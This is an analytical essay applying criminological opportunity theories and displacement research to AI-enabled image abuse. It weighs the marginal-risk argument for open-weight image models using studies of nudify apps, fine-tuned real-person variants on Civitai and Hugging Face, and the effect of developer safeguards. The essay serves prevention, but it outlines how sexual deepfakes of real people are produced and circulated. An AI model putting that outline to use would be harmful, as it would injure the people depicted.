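# Opportunity theories of crime and AI-enabled harassment

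## Opportunity theories of crime and how they apply to harassment

Opportunity theories of crime explain crime by the situations that make an act possible, easy, safe or rewarding. They took shape in Britain and the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, when most criminologists were studying why some people become offenders and others do not. Researchers first applied them to burglary, car theft and vandalism, and later to offences that ordinary people commit, such as tax evasion, drink-driving and sexual harassment. They also bear on a current dispute about how much generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or sound on request, adds to harassment. Some people hold that it adds little because photo editors and anonymous accounts already made the same acts possible. The risk it adds beyond such existing tools is its marginal risk.

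In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a pupil copies a classmate's photograph from her social media page and puts it through a nudify app (a website, app or bot that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude). Within minutes he has a sexual deepfake, a fabricated sexual image of a real person made without her consent, and he sends it to a group chat. He had no such plan the day before and has no skill with images. He may be cruel, bored or keen to impress his friends, but so are plenty of pupils who never do this. Several features of the situation helped him. The photograph was publicly visible, the tool cost little and needed no training, nobody who would have objected saw him use it, and he could reach an audience from the same phone.

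### Offenders, targets and guardians

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out routine activity theory in 1979. According to the theory, a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. Ronald Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, describes how they used their original evidence to try to show that changes in daily life largely explained the rise in American household burglary between 1960 and 1970. More people lived alone and more women went out to work, so more homes stood empty during the day. Televisions and other electrical goods had also become easier to carry. Burglary could rise for these reasons even if the number of would-be burglars stayed the same.

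National trends that rise together are weak evidence of cause, and Clarke acknowledges that studies of whole countries rarely produce anything useful for prevention. Smaller studies also suggest that opportunity matters. Researchers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, found that whether a boy ran away or reoffended while living in a probation hostel or training school seemed to depend more on how the place was run than on his personality or background. Experiments by Hartshorne and May had already shown in 1928 that children's dishonesty varied with how closely adults supervised them.

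In this literature, a guardian is anyone or anything whose presence discourages an offence, such as a neighbour, a teacher, a moderator or a system that logs what users do. A place manager is someone responsible for a particular setting, such as a bus driver, a bar owner or whoever runs an online forum. Felson later added the "intimate handler", someone who knows the likely offender well enough to hold him back, and Clarke added crime facilitators, the tools an offence depends on, such as guns, cars or credit cards. A nudify app fits the definition of a crime facilitator well.

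Cohen and Felson had in mind crimes of direct contact, in which an offender meets a person or lays hands on property. The pupil's offence is a form of image abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or fabricated. He needs only a photograph of the girl, which he can copy at any hour from another town, so he never has to meet her. The requirement that the elements of a crime come together at one place and time therefore applies only loosely. The offender needs the photograph and the tool on one screen while nobody who might object is looking, which is much easier than finding an empty house on an unwatched street.

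### How offenders weigh an act

Routine activity theory includes almost no account of how offenders think. Derek Cornish and Clarke supplied one in the mid-1980s with the rational choice perspective, which treats crime as purposeful behaviour. Offenders want commonplace things (money, status, sex, excitement) and choose how to get them. Economists had already modelled crime as a calculation of costs and benefits, but Cornish and Clarke thought those models left out rewards with no cash value and assumed that offenders calculate far more carefully than most do. In their account, offenders decide quickly, with little information, and sometimes badly.

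They also distinguished the decision to become involved in some kind of crime, which can take months or years, from the decision to commit a particular act, which may take a minute and depends mostly on the immediate situation. Opportunity theorists concentrate on the second decision. For the pupil, it covers the time between having the idea and pressing send.

Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence* (2017) reviewed the research and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, offenders move to the adult courts at 18 and face markedly higher penalties, yet Lee and McCrary found almost no drop in offending at that age. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious offence, did lower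 arrest rates by about 20% among people with two strikes, but the cost of the added imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. Evidence for the effect of certainty includes a randomised experiment that roughly doubled police patrols at high-crime spots and reduced calls about crime there by 6% to 13%.

Nagin's explanation for the gap is that much of the cost of getting caught has nothing to do with the sentence. Family and friends find out, and the offender loses standing or a job. A little arithmetic makes the point. Call the chance of discovery *p*, the formal penalty *s* and the informal cost *i*, so that the expected cost of an offence is *p* × (*s* + *i*). Let *p* be 1 in 20, *s* be 1 and *i* be 4, in arbitrary units. The expected cost is then 0.25. Doubling the penalty raises it to 0.30, while doubling the chance of discovery raises it to 0.50. A pupil whose parents and classmates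 would be appalled has a high *i* and, on most evenings, a very low *p*. (In a group of friends who would laugh, *i* is low too, and the argument weakens.)

The POP Center's *Step 40*, the page on risk in a US policing manual, gives a second reason, drawn from interviews with offenders. Offenders focus on the risk of capture because they can do a great deal to avoid it by taking care, but can do little about the punishment once they are caught.

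The certainty of being caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows. In an experiment with unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail got people to pay, and Nagin concludes that the consequence need not be harsh but has to be real. His evidence comes from police and prisons, and almost all of it concerns the chance of apprehension, not the later chances of prosecution, conviction and sentence. The effect of visible policing may not carry over to private acts on a phone. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which visible officers do less to deter, was less affected. A pupil alone with an app is closer to the fraudster in this respect. Raising the pupil's risk of being caught would take something other than patrols, such as records that tie an image to an account or recipients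 who report it.

### Changing the situation

Situational crime prevention applies these theories by changing the setting of a specific crime so that the crime takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. By 1997, Clarke had added another aim, removing the excuses offenders make to themselves, and his book that year listed sixteen techniques. Cornish and Clarke expanded the list in 2003 to 25 techniques in five groups. The College of Policing, the British police's professional body, still uses that version in *What is situational crime prevention?*

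The most familiar group of techniques, increasing the effort, includes target hardening, which means making the target itself harder to attack or misuse. Screens on London post office counters in the 1980s cut robberies by 40% on a conservative estimate. A girl who sets her account to private so that strangers cannot copy her photographs is also hardening a target. An image generator that blocks requests to sexualise real people also increases the effort, but it does so by controlling the offender's tool, without requiring the girl to do anything.

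Harassers often rely on anonymity, so caller ID is a standard way to increase their risk. *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists gender-neutral phone directories as a way to reduce the rewards, because a man cannot use them to pick out women to frighten. Online, the reward is often an audience, so a moderator who removes an image before classmates see it takes away most of the reward.

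The group called reducing provocations came later. Richard Wortley noticed that crowding, discomfort and rude treatment set off violence in both prisons and pubs. According to the POP Center, he argued that prevention had focused too much on opportunity and too little on what provokes people. The example in this group closest to harassment is a ban on racial slurs. The last group, removing excuses, is based on the observation that people who break rules tend to have excuses, such as "he deserved it" or "I was only borrowing it". Someone who makes a fake nude might tell himself that it is a joke, or that it does no harm because the body is not the victim's. A school code that calls the act harassment removes that excuse. Clarke insists that such a message should appear where people decide whether to break the rule. A "Shoplifting is stealing" sign counts as a situational measure in a shop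 with a theft problem, but on a school noticeboard it is an attempt to improve character, which is a different and slower project.

The groups overlap, since a measure that slows an offender down also gives others more time to notice him. One objection to all of them is that a blocked offender will simply go elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement, and it can involve a change of place, time, method, target or type of crime. The 2009 guide *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, from the COPS Office, the arm of the US Justice Department that supports local policing, defines these forms, and each has a counterpart in harassment. Someone banned from one platform may open an account on another, or wait until the moderators are off shift. He may switch from an AI app to a photo editor, pick a classmate whose profile is still public, or send threats instead of pictures. If he stops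 and a different pupil starts, the guide treats this as replacement rather than displacement, because no offender has moved.

Displacement can still leave people better off if the displaced offences are fewer or less serious, or worse off if the new offences do more damage or fall on more vulnerable people. The opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, is a fall in offences beyond the places or acts that a measure targeted. For example, ordinary bullying by phone might also decline after a school acts against fake nudes. Researchers have to measure which effect is larger.

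### The steps of an offence

The first requirement in Clarke's definition of situational prevention is that a measure target a highly specific form of crime. He illustrates this with Poyner and Webb's study of burglary in a British city. Burglars after cash and jewellery mostly walked to older houses near the centre, while burglars after televisions drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere inconspicuous to park. Stronger doors and windows suited the first problem, and more visible parking areas suited the second. "Image abuse" is as broad a label as "burglary", covering acts by vindictive former husbands as well as bored pupils.

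A crime script breaks an offence into ordered steps, from preparation to aftermath. Cornish brought the idea into criminology in 1994 and used it to find the points at which someone could interrupt an offender. He took it from cognitive psychology, where a script is a familiar sequence of actions that people carry out without much thought. A New Zealand study, *Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse*, applies the method to people who abused intimate images of a current or former partner. Using court records from 2015 to 2018 covering 18 offenders, 17 of them men, it identifies three scripts: threats followed by extortion or release of the images, getting into the victim's phone and releasing what was there, and secret filming. Eleven of the 18 each offended on a single day.

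Eighteen cases that a court chose to publish cannot show how common each script is, and they leave out offenders who were never caught. They do show that image abuse used to require a real intimate image, which the offender in all three scripts got through the relationship, by getting into a phone or by hiding a camera. The researchers excluded acquaintances with no romantic or sexual history, so their sample would not include a case like the pupil's. He needed only a clear photograph. A script for his offence might run as follows.

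| Step | What makes it easy | Measures that act at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | He sees her every day; friends egg him on | Teachers who deal with earlier teasing (provocation); a school code that names the act (excuses) |
| Getting a photograph | Her pictures are open to anyone | Private accounts and limits on copying (effort, by target hardening) |
| Finding a tool | Adverts, search results and app shops lead to one | Removal from shops and search results, refusal of payment services (effort) |
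| Making the image | Software does the work and nobody is watching | Tools that refuse (effort); account records (risk); a warning on screen (excuses) |
| Sharing it | The group chat is already there | Recipients who report it (risk); fast removal and blocking of copies (reward) |

The first and last steps take place among other people, so ordinary guardians can intervene, such as a friend who tells him to stop or a recipient who shows a teacher. The three steps in between can all happen in a bedroom, and then the only possible guardians are the companies that host the photograph, list the tool or run it. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. If he uses one on his own computer, there may be no guardian while he makes the image.

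Timing also matters. A measure that stops the image from being made can spare the girl entirely. Measures that act at the sharing step become less useful with every copy that gets through, but they may still mean that three people see the image instead of three hundred.

### Motive and blame

Motive still matters in these theories. Clarke criticizes older criminology for explaining the offender and treating that as an explanation of the crime. He wants to show how dispositions "interact with situational factors", and his model of criminal opportunity includes the upbringing and social conditions that other criminologists study. Cohen and Felson declined to speculate about where motivation comes from, and critics object that this leaves out the part that most needs explaining. But a motivated offender is one of their three conditions. If nobody wants a fake nude of a classmate, the app does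 not harm her, however easy it is to use.

Clarke also argues that situational measures can work against strongly motivated offences. He points out that homicide rates depend heavily on the availability of handguns, and that even angry or determined people take some account of difficulty and risk. He would determine the limits of the approach by closely studying specific offences, including sexual ones.

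The theories do not imply that victims are to blame either, although the vocabulary can sound that way. A "suitable" target is suitable from the offender's point of view, which is not a judgement of the person. The two are easily confused, particularly in the related research on lifestyles, which links a person's risk to her exposure to likely offenders and suggests lowering it by changing what she does. For a girl with a school photograph online, that would mean staying out of view, which is a heavy burden on her and protects her badly, since any classmate can take a new picture. Most of the measures in the table are for others to carry out. Clarke writes of the organisations "whose products, services and operations spawn opportunities" for crime, and the POP Center tells police to find the owner of a problem, the business or agency whose way of operating allows it to arise. In the pupil's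 case the possible owners are the school, the firm that runs the app, the shop that lists it and the platform that carries the picture.

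## Open image models and the marginal-risk argument

The developer of the image model that the app runs on may also be responsible for the pupil's case. Many nudify apps rely on open-weight models. People who favour publishing these models have an argument that would clear the developer of most of the blame.

According to the marginal-risk argument, a developer should answer only for the harm that a new model adds. Nobody blames the maker of a new kitchen knife for every stabbing committed with it, since nearly all the attackers would have found another knife. People faked nudes with photo editors long before image generators existed, and face-swapping programs later made this easier. If a developer withholds a new model, a man set on humiliating a woman can use one of those tools instead, and she is no better off. Meanwhile, artists lose a tool, researchers can't inspect the model, and a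 few large companies keep control of the technology.

The principle has weakened some alarming claims. An open language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can Wikipedia. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) uses that case to show why the comparison matters. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other people adapt to their own uses. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that build or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, so the group was unlikely to be hostile to openness.

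### Six steps and two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues turned the principle into a six-step procedure based on threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. They applied it to altered intimate images and to software that searches other software for security flaws. The table summarises both analyses.

| Step | Altered intimate images | Automated detection of software flaws |
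|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know and of public figures | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
| Describe the risk without open models | Photoshop, then face-swapping; a bot on the messaging app Telegram produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women | Attackers have long had automated tools, and one good flaw is enough for them |
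| Describe the defences without open models | Platforms can remove images, but the software has already spread widely | Defenders run the same tools, fix flaws early and pay outsiders who report them |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | People adapt open models to depict a specific person, and non-experts can then use the result; several incidents did clear harm | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model |
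| Judge how easily new defences could work | Models run on phones and laptops, so recalling them is not feasible; acting against tailored models and against distribution is | AI also helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems |
| State the assumptions | People will go on misusing released models even if later ones are safer | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them |

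"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk for intimate images, with no easy defence, and low marginal risk for detecting software vulnerabilities. Its framework is therefore poor support for the claim that generative AI adds little to image abuse.

The low rating for flaw detection dates from February 2024 and is now dated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks by a large international group of experts, describes AI agents that find previously unknown software flaws, which both attackers and defenders can use. Kapoor and colleagues had written that marginal risk would change as models and defences did.

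Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies of different misuses and found six of them incomplete. For intimate images, they chose Lakatos's 2023 report on the trade in "undressing" pictures, which showed that the sites had tens of millions of visitors. The report did not compare open models with closed ones or with Photoshop, so on its own it could not establish how much risk open models had added. They did not think this made the report wrong.

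They also did not offer the framework as a rule for deciding whether to publish a model. It has no method for weighing the benefits of publication against the risks, and it covers only dangers people have already thought of.

### Who crosses the threshold

The knife comparison assumes that everyone who would use the new tool would have used the old one. Opportunity theories give a reason to doubt this, and a simple inequality makes the reason precise. A person offends when

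G > E + pS

where G is what he expects to gain and E is the effort. As before, p is the chance of being caught, and S now combines the formal and informal costs. The right-hand side is his threshold.

A cheaper tool lowers E. It may also lower p, because someone without the skill to fake a picture no longer has to ask another person to do it. The number of images then rises because people whose gain lies between the old and new thresholds start offending, and existing offenders offend more often.

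The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let p be 1 in 20 and S be 40, so that pS is 2. Faking one convincing nude takes 50 units of effort in a photo editor and 3 in a nudify app. Adding pS gives a threshold for each picture of 52 with the editor and 5 with the app. In each of two towns, two people have a gain above 52 and were already making fakes. The first picture is worth 60 to each of them, and the next four are worth 40, 20, 10 and 4. Each of them therefore makes one picture with the editor and four with the app. The towns differ only in how many other people have a gain between 5 and 52. Each of these newcomers is assumed to make one picture.

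| | Newcomers | Pictures before the app | Pictures after the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Town B | 198 | 2 | 206 |

The same tool makes pictures easier to produce by the same amount in both towns, but the number of pictures increases about fivefold in one and a hundredfold in the other. Everyone in both towns could already use a photo editor, so that doesn't explain the difference. The size of the increase depends on how many people in each town were just below the old threshold for making pictures.

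The Telegram bot in the table is some evidence that real places resemble Town B. It used older AI techniques, and people generated more than 100,000 images with it once making them had become trivial. A few users may have made thousands each, though, so the total doesn't show how many people used it. Surveys measure victims more directly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% reported that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The survey has no matching figure from before the tools existed, and it misses victims who never found out. Most of the other evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, which grow when journalists pay more attention as well as when offenders do more.

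In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, examined open models for the president. *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, a chapter of its report, finds that open models increase the marginal risk of intimate-image abuse compared with both closed models and older technology. NTIA explains that realistic fakes used to require considerable skill with photo-editing tools and a lot of time, which fits the inequality. The agency also worried that the volume of AI-made abuse material would overwhelm moderators and police. If it does, p falls for everyone, including people who still use a photo editor.

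### The choice of baseline

Every estimate of marginal risk compares the new technology with a baseline. Using photo editing in 2009 as the baseline can lead to the opposite conclusion from using an open model released last month.

Under the strict definition in NTIA's *Background* chapter, a risk from open models is marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, exceeds the risk from search engines and other existing technology, and adds to the risk from open models already in circulation. Most organisations that commented supported some form of marginal analysis, among them Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

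NTIA's report covered models with at least 10 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and treated smaller models as part of the existing technology. No open image generator was that large when NTIA wrote the report. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model that people had already adapted for abuse apps, had 860 million parameters. NTIA still discussed image abuse, by extrapolating from the small models. Under a strict reading of these definitions, a much larger image model that did the same harm as the small ones would add no marginal risk.

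The most serious objection is to the requirement to compare a new model with those already in circulation. If ten releases in a row each cut the total cost of making a fake in the invented towns by a fifth, the cost falls from 52 to about 5.6. A rule against releases that cut the cost by more than a quarter, compared with the release before, would allow all ten. Together they remove nearly 90% of the cost, but no single developer would be accountable under the rule.

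The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, raises this objection, warning that small marginal risks could accumulate and lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. The 2026 edition repeats the warning. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is blunter, calling it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to justify each open release by the previous one. Nobody can recall published weights as a company can withdraw a closed model, so the baseline can rise but never fall.

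Developers do make comparisons of this kind. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared the company's planned open model with three Chinese open models and with a version of OpenAI's o3 that would not refuse requests. They studied severe harms from language models, such as cyberattacks, and said the comparison would not settle the release decision by itself.

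Defenders of the framework can reply that Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones, and leave the choice to the analyst. They can also point to NTIA, which states that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. NTIA looks at existing models because a restriction can only withhold weights that are not yet public, so a government considering a restriction needs to know what the next model would add.

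That last reply is sound for a minister deciding whether to block one release, who should compare the world with that release to the world without it. But the claim that generative AI has added little to harassment covers the whole series of releases, so its baseline has to stay fixed at a date before the series began, such as 2021. It would still be hard to divide responsibility among many developers, but a fixed baseline would count the total harassment added by all the releases.

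NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting model weights at the time, but it did not rule out future restrictions. That conclusion covered large open models in general, though the agency also found that open models had already made intimate-image abuse worse.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) keeps the comparison with existing tools but proposes repeating it after release when set conditions are met, because people continue to modify models they have downloaded. It would also apply the most scrutiny to open models that exceed the best closed ones, and much less to those well behind. This approach makes sense for dangers that only the most capable models pose, but it suits image abuse badly, because a model far behind the best can still produce a fake that seriously harms a student.

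### Variants that depict real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how people had adapted open image models up to December 2024. Users can fine-tune a model by training it further on a small set of examples. If the examples are photographs of one person, the resulting variant produces new pictures of that person on request. The researchers collected data from Hugging Face, a general library of AI models, and Civitai, a site for sharing image models and variants.

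One study found 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, with 14.9 million downloads since the site opened in November 2022. It looked more closely at 2,083 variants of two model families that depicted real people, and 96% of these depicted women. The tag was applied loosely, since more than a thousand of the variants carried an Instagram label and one showed a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers.

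All of these variants came from just 2,804 users, one of whom uploaded 975. There were about 5,300 downloads for every uploader. In terms of the inequality, a small group accepted a fairly high E and so lowered E for a very large group. An ordinary user with a good home computer could prepare a variant, and almost half of the uploaders shared only one.

The timing of uploads matters to the dispute over which baseline to use. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open model that users could adapt more cheaply than earlier ones. Stable Diffusion had been freely available for two years by then, so anyone judging Flux against the previous open model might have expected little change. By December, 44% of the Flux variants of the most common type on Civitai depicted real people. The study had no comparison group, and the site was already growing, so Flux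 may not account for the whole increase.

Downloads are not images, and images of real people are not always sexual. Only 14.5% of the celebrity variants carried the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit one. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to keep quiet about what a variant was for. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, on ethical grounds, so they could not test what the variants would produce. They also had no view of variants that people shared privately. (Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes closed image models, while doing the research.)

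### What developers chose

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, argue that choices by a few companies largely determine how easy this abuse becomes. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI co-wrote both this paper and the 25-author marginal-risk framework by Kapoor and colleagues. The two are easy to reconcile, since Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk open models add, while Kamachee and colleagues ask how much of that risk the developers could have prevented.

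Two image generators from 2022 allow a rough comparison of closed and open models. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and kept it on its own computers. It filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, and suspended suspicious users. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0, which had learned from web images that included sexual content. Its safeguards were mainly licence terms that nobody could enforce and a filter that users could switch off. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Derivatives of Stable Diffusion became common tools for making such images.

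The operator of a closed model can act as a guardian, but it may not do so. The fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model, and xAI deliberately let its closed model Grok produce sexual video.

Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for its next version, Stable Diffusion 2.0, and users complained that it was useless for sexual content. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 adult variants of the 1.x models and 186 of the 2.x models, a ratio of about 199 to 1. That ratio overstates the filter's effect, because 2.x was unpopular for everything. From the proportions they give, ordinary variants of 1.x outnumbered those of 2.x by about 80 to 1. A fairer measure is the number of adult variants per ordinary one, which was 0.49 for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x. Filtering seems to have cut this ratio by more than half, but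 it did not affect the 1.x models, which stayed online.

Video generators were reaching a similar level of realism in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues searched general and adult forums for the names of ten popular families of open video models. Two of the ten accounted for 86% of the hits on three adult forums and 40% on three general ones. On Civitai, a single family accounted for 94% of the adult videos but also 91% of the others, so some of this concentration reflects the family's general popularity. The counts also cover all kinds of adult content, most of which may involve no real person, and the researchers had to assume that intimate deepfakes follow the same pattern.

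The developers published little about prevention. Four of the ten mentioned filtering their training data, each in less than a paragraph, and none reported testing how their model behaved after fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten and got one short reply. The developer of one of the most heavily misused model families reported filtering, but it evidently was not enough.

Kamachee and colleagues also answer a fatalistic version of the marginal-risk argument, which they call "cat-out-of-the-bag". It holds that one more careful developer changes nothing because capable models are already public. They reply that even imperfect friction works, and cite a finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The parallel is imperfect, since someone blocked from pirating a film can buy it, while fake nudes have no lawful version to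 buy. But the inequality supports their reply. Suppose 150 of the 198 newcomers in Town B have a gain between 5 and 15. If search engines and app shops drop the app, so that finding it takes 10 more units of effort, the threshold rises from 5 to 15 and the number of pictures falls from 206 to 54. The most determined offenders carry on almost as before. Kamachee and colleagues add that many perpetrators are minors, whom a little friction is likely to stop.

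Friction can apply at several points between the developer and the user, so *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps all the technologies behind AI-made intimate images.

### Civitai's ban

In May 2025, after new regulation and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all model variants made to recreate real people's likenesses, which provided a real test of friction. Its earlier policy had prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site but left unclear whether users could host the variants that produced them. The technology news site 404 Media, whose reporting Kamachee and colleagues rely on for these events, called the ban a "major blow" to the trade in non-consensual AI pornography.

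There was already some reason to think a clear rule would work on Civitai. The site explicitly banned photorealistic depictions of children and enforced the ban by blocking uploads, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants that broke it.

Users responded to the 2025 ban by organising to save the banned variants, and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face also prohibited sexual content without the consent of the people shown, but it was slow to remove the variants after complaints, and some stayed up for nearly five months. Some of the variants on Hugging Face depicted celebrities who had been minors when the source pictures were taken.

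The figure of 5,000 is about 15% of the 34,439 celebrity variants that Hawkins and colleagues had counted five months before the ban. The two figures do not describe exactly the same collection, and users may have kept many more variants on private drives or moved them to sites that nobody counted. The number of variants is also a poor measure of how much people use them. A casual visitor to Civitai could come across them while browsing, but a visitor to Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million models of every kind, would probably have to know what to look for. Kamachee and colleagues give no download figures from before and after the ban, so its effect on the number of people making these images remains unknown.

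## Whether blocked crime moves elsewhere

Critics of situational prevention expect all blocked offenders to move elsewhere, as the people who copied Civitai's banned variants to Hugging Face did. They argue that crime comes from lasting causes such as poverty, upbringing or a grudge, which a lock or a ban doesn't remove. A determined person therefore finds another way, and the measure changes the pattern of crime but not the amount.

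The claim that generative AI adds little to harassment depends on the same assumption as the objection to prevention, that people without one tool will use another. Evidence that blocked offenders often give up would weaken both.

Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), compared what different theories predict. Theories that place the cause of crime in the offender predict that displacement is close to inevitable. Routine activity theory predicts that crime will simply fall when there are fewer suitable targets or more guardians. The rational choice perspective falls in between, predicting that a blocked offender will switch only if another act offers roughly the same benefit without much more effort or risk. Interviews with burglars that Bennett and Wright published in 1984 give this some support. If something stopped them, 43% said they would look for another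 opportunity, and some took it as bad luck and gave up for the day.

### The change in Britain's gas supply

The hardest test of the objection that blocked crime moves elsewhere comes from research on suicide. In the early 1960s the gas piped into British homes was toxic, and in 1963 it accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Over the next twelve years the supply became non-toxic for reasons unrelated to suicide prevention, and gas suicides almost ceased. Clarke and Pat Mayhew found in 1988 that annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides were increasing in most other European countries.

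Forty percent of the 5,714 suicides in 1963 is about 2,290, which leaves about 3,430 by other methods. The total then fell by about 2,000, whereas it would have stayed near 5,700 if everyone had turned to another method. Suicides by other methods rose by only about 260, which is a rough estimate of how much substitution there could have been.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that suicides by gas fell in every age and sex group as the gas supply became less toxic. Other suicides generally rose, markedly so in some groups. Some of that rise may be substitution, but unemployment was also rising. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicides not involving gas from 1955 to 1980. They thought the link was complex and probably indirect.

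Scotland and the Netherlands also removed toxic gas from homes, but their suicide rates rose. A comparison published in 1989 attributed this to a general increase in suicide that hid a smaller effect of the gas change, but it could not rule out substitution. The figures for England and Wales are strong evidence against complete displacement, but much weaker evidence that no displacement occurred.

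Clarke and Mayhew concluded that opportunity matters even for deeply motivated acts such as suicide. The comparison with harassment has limits, because Britain's switch to nontoxic household gas eventually reached every home, and nobody stood to profit from offering a replacement for the toxic gas. A man who loses access to a nudify app has other sellers competing for his business.

### Steering locks in Germany and Britain

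*Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) compares the results of fitting steering locks to cars in West Germany and Britain, which had different rules for them. The locks keep a thief from steering a parked car.

West Germany required the locks on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and on existing ones by the end of June 1962. In 1963 thefts of motor vehicles were 20% lower than in 1960. An earlier Home Office study had put the fall in car thefts at 63%, but its 1960 figures included motorcycles and its 1963 figures did not. Since the police did not count cars separately before 1963, nobody knows how much car theft fell at first. The theft rate for cars and other four-wheeled vehicles kept falling through the 1970s.

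Thefts of mopeds and motorcycles rose steeply over the same period, and by 1980 they made up 70% of all vehicle thefts. The law did not cover the slowest mopeds, so some thieves may have switched to them. Webb also points out that a steering lock is easier to break on handlebars, and a thief can wheel a motorcycle away or lift a light moped. After West Germany introduced a helmet law, motorcycle thefts fell sharply around 1980, and thieves did not go back to cars. Webb takes this as evidence that protecting every car at once had ended a habit of car theft among young people.

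In Britain, under a voluntary agreement, manufacturers fitted locks only to new cars, starting with new models in 1970 and extending to all new cars in 1971. In a sample of thefts, new cars fell from 20.9% of the cars stolen in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. Over the same four years, the risk of theft for older cars nearly doubled, and vehicle thefts nationally rose by 42%.

Thieves switching targets cannot explain all of that increase. For every 100 car thefts in 1969, thefts of new cars fell from about 21 to 7 by 1973, while thefts of older cars rose from about 79 to 135. These figures are rough because they apply shares from a sample to a national total. Thefts of new cars fell by 14 and thefts of older ones rose by 56, so car theft must have been rising for other reasons too. If total thefts would have risen by the same 42% without the locks, the locks only redirected thieves. If total thefts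 would have risen further, the locks also prevented some.

Steering locks spread as people replaced their cars. In 1973, 37% of cars in London had them, and researchers expected 81% to have them by 1980. The rate of vehicle theft in England and Wales rose fairly slowly in the 1980s, from 169 to 204 per 10,000 vehicles, while thefts from inside vehicles doubled. Police also recovered a shrinking share of stolen vehicles, which suggests that the locks put off joyriders more than professionals. *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a later Home Office report, also credits steering locks with checking the rise in thefts.

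If only one company adds safeguards to its image generator, people can still use unprotected ones, much as British thieves could still steal older cars after 1971, when only new cars had to have steering locks. A law that binds every provider is closer to West Germany's rule, which required locks on all cars. But Britain's unprotected cars were eventually scrapped, while published model weights stay usable for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

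### What the reviews found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention measures. The evaluations contained 574 observations, each a separate check for displacement, where crime moves elsewhere, or diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls beyond the measure's target. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%, so at least 47% showed neither.

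The guide for police by Guerette (2009), *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, gives a breakdown by type, though its counts add up to 572.

| What could change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Nearly half of the observations, and about two thirds of the cases of diffusion, concern place. For the other four types together, which matter more for online harassment, displacement appeared in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%.

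These percentages measure how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved. The amount matters because displacement can occur while crime falls overall. Bowers and colleagues evaluated a burglary scheme in 2004 that restricted access to the backs of houses. Burglars gradually made more use of the front, but burglary in the area still fell substantially. Guerette and Bowers could estimate the net effect for only 13 of the 102 evaluations, and only for displacement to other places. Where offences had moved, fewer moved on average than were prevented.

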